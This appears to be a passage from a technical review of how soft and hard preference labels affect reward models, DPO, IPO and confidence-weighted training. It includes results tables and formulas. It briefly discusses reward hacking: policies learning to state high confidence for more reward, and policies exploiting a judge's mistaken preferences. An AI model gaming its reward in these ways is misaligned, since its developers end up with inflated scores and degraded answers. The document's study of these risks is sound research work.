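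The effect of label choice on policies was tested by training Llama3-8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the model to state its confidence. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
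|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.21 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.22 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 |
| The same, with a corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.05 |

Ordinary PPO did not worsen expected calibration error (ECE) in this test, partly because accuracy rose. ECE worsened when the model had to state its confidence during training and could earn a higher reward by stating high confidence.

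To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it on extra comparisons between two copies of the same answer, one with high confidence and one with low confidence. They labelled the high-confidence copy as better if the answer was a preferred one, and the low-confidence copy as better if it was a rejected one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO with the corrected reward model gave an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than PPO with the uncorrected one.

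The other method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence, scores the remaining answer, and then adjusts the score:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 when the policy states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 when it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1, so high confidence raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

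The corrected reward model learned from hard labels, so hard labels don't necessarily teach a reward model to favour confident wording. The choice of comparisons matters more. Soft labels can also teach this preference, because if 60% of people prefer the more assertive of two answers, a perfectly calibrated label of 0.6 still rewards assertiveness. Hard labels might amplify such a slight preference, but the study did not test this because it did not vary the label format.

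### Does a better-calibrated reward produce a better policy?

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of the policy trained with it. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine reward models. For each model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt (the "chosen" answer) with a lower-ranked one drawn at random.

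One policy was trained on each resulting dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning step. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the policies and three untrained models.

Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of how well people liked the policy. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers used a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompts rather than its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, were *negatively* correlated with the policies' results, so a high score did not guarantee a useful reward model.

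Accuracy predicted the outcome better than the study's Brier score did. But this is weak evidence about the calibration of preference labels, because that Brier score assessed how reward models compared whole language models, not individual pairs of answers. More importantly, the reward models only selected the chosen and rejected answers. Multiplying all their scores by ten would have produced the same training data, so the size of the reward gaps could not affect the policies.

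The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only nine policies. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four were slightly below the original model's 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The size of the reward could matter in the experiments by Agnihotri and Kapoor. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs. A judge rated one answer at a time, and the reward was the probability it gave that the answer was correct. The experiments used no preference labels or separately trained reward model. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

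| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Token probabilities of the Qwen judge | 75.5% |
| Probabilities of FxAI-DM | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with either judge clearly improved the policy, and FxAI-DM worked about as well as the answer key without access to the correct answers. FxAI-DM had about half the calibration error of the token probabilities on the policy's own answers (an ECE of 0.074 compared with 0.141), but this brought at most a small gain. The 1.3-point difference between the judges is not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and each reward had only one training run.

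Even a significant difference would not have isolated the effect of calibration, because both judges had received the same Platt correction and FxAI-DM was also better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Either advantage could have only a limited effect. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so the policy could learn almost nothing useful from the rewards in those groups.

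The runs differed in answer length, which the accuracy figures don't measure. The average answer grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with FxAI-DM and 1,049 with the answer key, but only to 856 with the token probabilities. The paper interprets the longer answers as a sign of learning rather than exploitation, because the answer key lengthened them about as much.

They also found no sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. FxAI-DM's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps. This is reassuring for mathematics, but the run was short, and a judge of tone or helpfulness may be easier to exploit.

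Another run, on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, suggests how a small gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers might slow learning. The reward combined FxAI-DM's probability with partial credit for correct steps. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 from the answer key. After 50 steps of training, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

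The smaller gap is a plausible reason for the slower progress, because this training did not rescale the rewards. But the judge gave only 65% of the correct answers a probability above 0.5, so its mistakes may have slowed progress just as much.

### What developers disclose about their labels

Some developers of recent models don't train a separate reward model on a judge's labels. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor's literature review, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced reward models that output a single score with the policy itself, which judges answers against a written rubric. Kimi K2 also learned from its own critiques, using a rubric and comparisons between pairs of answers. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric, then ranks the answers in a tournament of binary comparisons.

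According to the review, none of the three technical reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated. The Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

If Kimi K3's tournament records only the winner of each comparison, its verdicts are in effect hard labels, although answers still get graded rewards from their place in the ranking. The tournament also lacks a reward model trained on many comparisons, which could average out conflicting verdicts on similar answers before they affect the policy.

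## What happens when the labels train the policy directly, without a reward model?

When labels train the policy directly, a consistent hard label keeps moving the policy until training ends. A soft label can be used as a target, which sets the point where the policy should stop moving, or as a weight, which only makes the updates smaller. In the most detailed experiment on this question, soft labels did worse than hard ones as targets and better as weights.

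### The policy as its own reward model

The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls it a breakthrough in making this kind of training accessible. Rafailov and colleagues released it in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce reinforcement learning from human feedback. It took until the autumn for people to find data and settings that worked.

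DPO relies on the result that the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/β). Solving for the gap gives

$$d=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(1)/\pi(2)}{\pi_0(1)/\pi_0(2)}$$

The change in the policy's odds therefore implies a reward gap, and DPO puts this gap into the same cross-entropy loss that trains a reward model. The developer needs only the labelled pairs, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

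Suppose the starting policy is twice as likely to write answer 2 as answer 1, and the trained policy is three times as likely to write answer 1 as answer 2. The odds of answer 1 over answer 2 have grown by a factor of 6. At β = 0.1, the implied gap is 0.1 × ln 6 = 0.18, which corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.54. To reach 0.8, the odds would have to grow by a factor of about a million. The policy can spread this change over many tokens, and over 100 tokens it averages a factor of only 1.15 per token.

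### Why DPO has no stopping point with hard labels

Only an infinite gap between the two responses fits a hard label exactly, as in a reward model. But when the reward model is separate, its training stops while the gap is still finite, and the KL penalty then limits the policy however long reinforcement learning continues. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imperfect fit is an important restraint, which DPO loses by skipping the reward model.

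DPO can overfit to a small number of comparisons. If people prefer answer 1 with probability 0.8, three independent comparisons will all favour it 51% of the time. When they do, the policy that minimises the DPO loss on those three labels never writes answer 2, whatever the value of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy problem without a language model. They used three possible answers and compared each pair once. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every penalty strength they tried. A developer can stop training much earlier than that.

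DPO can also widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the loser falls further. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how a reward model ranks answers, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that both answers lose goes to answers that nobody compared. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports such a fall with hard-label DPO. It argues that open-ended writing can benefit from exploring other answers this way, but that a fall in the winner's probability may be harmful in mathematics and code.

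### IPO sets a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the cross-entropy loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\ln\frac{\pi(1)/\pi(2)}{\pi_0(1)/\pi_0(2)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

where answer 1 is the winner. The loss is zero when the log-odds have risen by 1/(2β), and a larger rise increases it again. If a policy starts out indifferent between two answers and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO heads for 100% in all three cases.

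Multiplying IPO's target by β gives an implied reward gap of 0.5, the gap DPO would learn from a label of 0.62. IPO with hard labels is therefore close to clamping. This also holds when verdicts conflict. If a share $q$ of similar comparisons favours answer 1, IPO's best gap is $q-0.5$, while labels clamped to 40–60% give a gap of roughly $0.8\,(q-0.5)$.

A finite target can be too small to change which answer the policy is more likely to write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds the same margin to whatever log-odds the policy had at the start. If the starting policy is 20 times as likely to write the worse answer, the margin at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better one by only 2.7, so the worse answer is still about seven times as likely.

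### The same soft label as a target and as a weight

Conservative DPO uses the soft label $p$ as the target, exactly as a reward model would:

$$L_{\text{target}}=-p\ln\sigma(d)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-d)$$

Geometric DPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* introduced, uses the label as a weight. It replaces the winner's probability with a blend, $\pi(1)^{p}\,\pi(2)^{1-p}$, and the loser's with the reverse, $\pi(1)^{1-p}\,\pi(2)^{p}$. When the loss divides one by the other, the exponents combine to $2p-1$:

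$$L_{\text{weight}}=-\ln\sigma\bigl((2p-1)\,d\bigr)$$

When the label $p$ is 1, conservative DPO and geometric DPO are both the same as ordinary DPO. The push on the gap $d$ is $p-\sigma(d)$ for conservative DPO and $(2p-1)\,[1-\sigma((2p-1)d)]$ for geometric DPO. The table compares the two for a doubtful label and a confident one.

| Current implied gap | Hard label | 0.55 as target | 0.55 as weight | 0.95 as target | 0.95 as weight |
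|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The two methods have equal gradients when the gap is zero and different ones once it grows. Conservative DPO stops widening the gap at 0.20 for a label of 0.55 and at 2.94 for a label of 0.95. Beyond those points it narrows the gap, which geometric DPO never does.

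Conservative DPO and geometric DPO differ most on a label of exactly 0.5. Conservative DPO pulls the gap between the two answers' implied rewards back to zero. This restores the starting policy's odds between the answers, which doesn't make them equally likely. In geometric DPO, the pair has zero weight and so has no effect on training.

The better treatment depends on why the label is 0.5. If the judge found the two answers equally good, the policy should unlearn any preference between them, as a reward model should. If the judge picked the answer shown first each time the order was swapped, the 0.5 shows only that it couldn't decide, and ignoring the pair is safer.

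Weighting doesn't stop the gap from growing without limit. If a judge always gives short answers a probability of 0.55, as in the earlier example, geometric DPO keeps widening the gap in their favour, only more slowly than hard-label DPO. In the earlier simple model of training on a single pair, it reaches a gap of 1.39 after about 29 units of training, compared with about 4 for a hard label.

Clamped labels would limit the gap when used as targets, just as they do in a reward model, but would widen it when used as weights. Nearly binary judgements clamped to 0.6 would all get a weight of 0.2, which is the same as running ordinary DPO with β one-fifth as large. If 90% of similar verdicts favour one answer, the best implied gap at the original β is 2.20 without clamping, 0.32 with clamped targets and 11 with clamped weights. Training would approach 11 slowly, but a developer who clamped the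 labels to make the policy more moderate could end up with a more extreme one. This follows from the formulas and is not an experimental finding.

### The experiments with PaLM 2

The geometric-averaging study compared all three versions of DPO on the same AI judgements. PaLM 2-L supplied the probabilities, averaged over both answer orders, and the researchers rounded them to get the hard labels. The study therefore compares soft and hard AI labels more directly than any of the reward model experiments do.

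The policy was the much smaller PaLM 2-XS. One of the tasks, Plasma Plan, asks for a list of steps towards an everyday goal such as seeing a movie. The researchers paired human-written plans with plans from PaLM 2-L to make about 60,000 training pairs, and tested the policies on 861 goals. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred each policy's answer to one from GPT-4.

| Training data | Before DPO | Hard labels | Soft labels as targets | Soft labels as weights |
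|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan without labels of 0.8 or more | 24.5% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

Weights ranked first in every test, but conservative DPO collapsed only on the plans. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it was within two points of hard labels.

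Even on the plans, the win rate exaggerates the differences, because it counts a verdict at 0.51 as a full win. The study also reports the average probability that the judge gave to each policy's plans, which was 54.3% for hard labels, 45.5% for soft targets and 55.9% for soft weights. On this measure, soft weights lead hard labels by 1.6 points instead of 6.2, and soft targets trail hard labels by 8.9 points instead of 30.5.

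The methods ranked in the same order on the plans when used to train two open models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B's plans beat PaLM 2-L's in 79.6% of comparisons when it was trained with hard labels, 74.3% with soft targets and 82.6% with soft weights.

Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowered geometric DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L by 4.4 points, from 85.5% to 81.1%, and hard-label DPO's by 3.6 points. Geometric DPO still had the highest win rate, but it wasn't more robust to wrong labels. A label flipped from 0.95 to 0.05 is just as confident, so the weight doesn't reduce its effect on training.

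### Ordinary preference data gave smaller differences

The dialogue and summary results above come from pairs that the researchers built by matching the preferred answer from each dataset with a new one from PaLM 2-L. They built new pairs because the judge's labels on the original ones were mostly extreme, with many at 0.95 or above. For summaries and helpful dialogue, most of the remaining labels were between 0.5 and 0.55. The prompts for those two tasks asked for a rationale, whereas the harmlessness prompt asked for an immediate verdict and produced a wider spread of labels. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning pushes verdicts to the extremes.

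The study also trained policies on the original pairs. This table shows how often they beat the preferred answers in each dataset.

| Original pairs | Hard labels | Soft labels as targets | Soft labels as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 86.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 76.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% |

Soft targets beat hard labels on two of the three datasets. They also beat them by 1.2 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness when the researchers trained one policy on helpful and harmless dialogue together, where the two goals conflict. A developer with ordinary preference data therefore has little reason to expect the collapse seen on the plans.

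### Better predictions, worse answers

A policy trained with DPO can also predict preferences, because its probabilities imply a reward gap for any pair. The researchers tested this on three sets of paired plans, with one plan from PaLM 2-L and the other from a human, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. All three versions of DPO did well on the pairs with human plans, which resemble the training data. The accuracy of hard-label DPO fell from 94.0% on those pairs to 61.6% on the pairs with GPT-4 and 66.3% on the pairs with GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO was the best predictor on average but wrote the worst plans.

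The paper explains this with an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, where a higher-numbered action always earns a higher reward. The training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70. The researchers drew 500,000 examples, labelled pairs with Bradley-Terry probabilities and fitted a reward with each loss. They then calculated the best policy by multiplying each action's frequency in the data by exp(reward).

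With soft targets, the fitted rewards were accurate, but the policy's most likely action was still in the low-reward cluster because that cluster was so common in the data. The other two losses exaggerated the rewards enough to move the policy to better actions. The most likely action matters because the language models in this study used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, however close the alternatives are.

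Suppose the starting policy writes one of two answers, a poor one 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the judge correctly gives the good one a probability of 0.8.

| Implied reward gap | β | Probability of the good answer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (accurate) | 1 | 31% | Poor |
| 3.00 (exaggerated) | 1 | 69% | Good |
| 1.39 (accurate) | 0.5 | 64% | Good |

Exaggerating the gap fixes the problem, but so does keeping the accurate gap and weakening the KL penalty. In this example the penalty is too strong for a policy that has to produce its single most likely answer, and the soft target is fine.

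The IPO results suggest that something similar happened with the plans. Hard-label IPO, which also has a finite target, beat GPT-4's plans only 31.5% of the time, close to conservative DPO's 35.7%. Using soft labels as IPO targets lowered this by one point. On helpful dialogue, however, IPO beat hard-label DPO by 21.7% to 16.2%. Perhaps the plans required a larger move away from the starting policy than any finite target allowed.

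The obvious test is to run conservative DPO with a smaller β. The study shows results at several values of β for hard-label and geometric DPO, but not for conservative DPO. On the plans, it used a β of 0.1 for conservative DPO and 0.3 for geometric DPO, whose weights shrink the updates. The collapse may therefore come from a poor choice of β for soft targets rather than a flaw in the targets themselves.

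### What carries over to a separate reward model?

In theory, the bandit result also applies to reward models. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same best policy for a given penalty if the reward model fits the preferences as well as possible and its rewards are finite. If the penalty is too strong, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on soft labels would therefore leave the policy too close to its common, mediocre answers.

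The remedy takes less work with a separate reward model, because a developer can keep the reward model and rerun only the reinforcement learning with a lower β. So the poor result for conservative DPO is not a reason to avoid soft targets when training a reward model.

The prediction results even favour soft targets. A reward model also has to compare answers unlike those in its training pairs, and hard-label DPO lost about 30 points of accuracy on such comparisons. But this accuracy measures agreement with PaLM 2-L. The predictors were also policies, so a reward model with its own scoring layer might behave differently.

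*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) combines the two approaches. It first trains a reward model and then trains the policy directly to match it, so the target is a finite reward gap instead of a hard label. This requires a reliable reward model, which is hard to get from noisy comparisons. The paper therefore also proposes a version that maximises the policy's worst-case improvement over a set of plausible reward models.

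### One model wrote, labelled and judged

PaLM 2-L wrote one answer in every new pair, labelled the pairs, helped to select the final checkpoint of each policy and judged the results. On Plasma Plan, the labelling and judging prompts were the same. The win rates therefore measure how well each policy learned PaLM 2-L's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

People agreed with PaLM 2-L's judgements on 81.3% of 861 comparisons between its own plans and those of GPT-3.5, which is somewhat reassuring. But that leaves enough disagreement for a policy to gain several points by producing plans that the judge prefers and people don't.

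Plan length may have affected the win rates. The judge was prompted to look for plans that were "complete" and "informative", and the win rates aren't corrected for length. For the paper's two sample DPO goals, the policy trained on soft targets wrote plans of three and six steps, the one trained on hard labels wrote six and eight, and the one trained with soft weights wrote seven and eleven. The win rates follow the same order. Three steps may well be enough for the goal "grab other dirty laundry", but two examples can't establish a pattern.

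The differences between methods were statistically significant across test prompts. However, the researchers trained only one policy per setting, so the tests don't account for variation between training runs.

### Confidence weights in 2026

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use the same factor, $2p-1$, but multiply the whole loss by it:

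$$L=-(2p-1)\,\ln\sigma(d)$$

Whether the factor sits inside or outside the logistic function matters once gaps are large. At a gap of 4.60, geometric DPO pushes a pair labelled 0.55 harder than one labelled 0.95 (0.04 against 0.01), because the factor is inside the function and shrinks the gap of the 0.55 pair much more. With the factor outside, the 0.95 pair always gets nine times the push of the 0.55 pair at the same gap.

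Their judges had 125 million or 500 million parameters and were trained on 30% of the human comparisons in each dataset. The judges then labelled the remaining pairs, which were used to train policies with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers scored each policy by how often an independent reward model preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's. This kept the same model from being both labeller and evaluator.

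Confidence-weighted DPO scored an average of 60.3% across three datasets with a 13-billion-parameter OPT policy, compared with 57.9% for an earlier hard-label method. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the scores were 75.6% and 74.8%. Weighting may not account for all of these modest gains, because the earlier method also trains its judge differently. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the earlier method's judges agreed with people about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for the judges used with confidence-weighted DPO.

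In a more informative comparison, the researchers replaced the weight $2p-1$ with $p$, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, so near ties kept about half the weight of clear wins. The Qwen policies' average score fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. This supports giving almost no weight to close comparisons, at least when the judge is weak and many of its close calls are little better than guesses. Afzali and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their main comparisons include neither conservative nor geometric DPO, so their results don't show whether a soft label works better as a weight than as a target.
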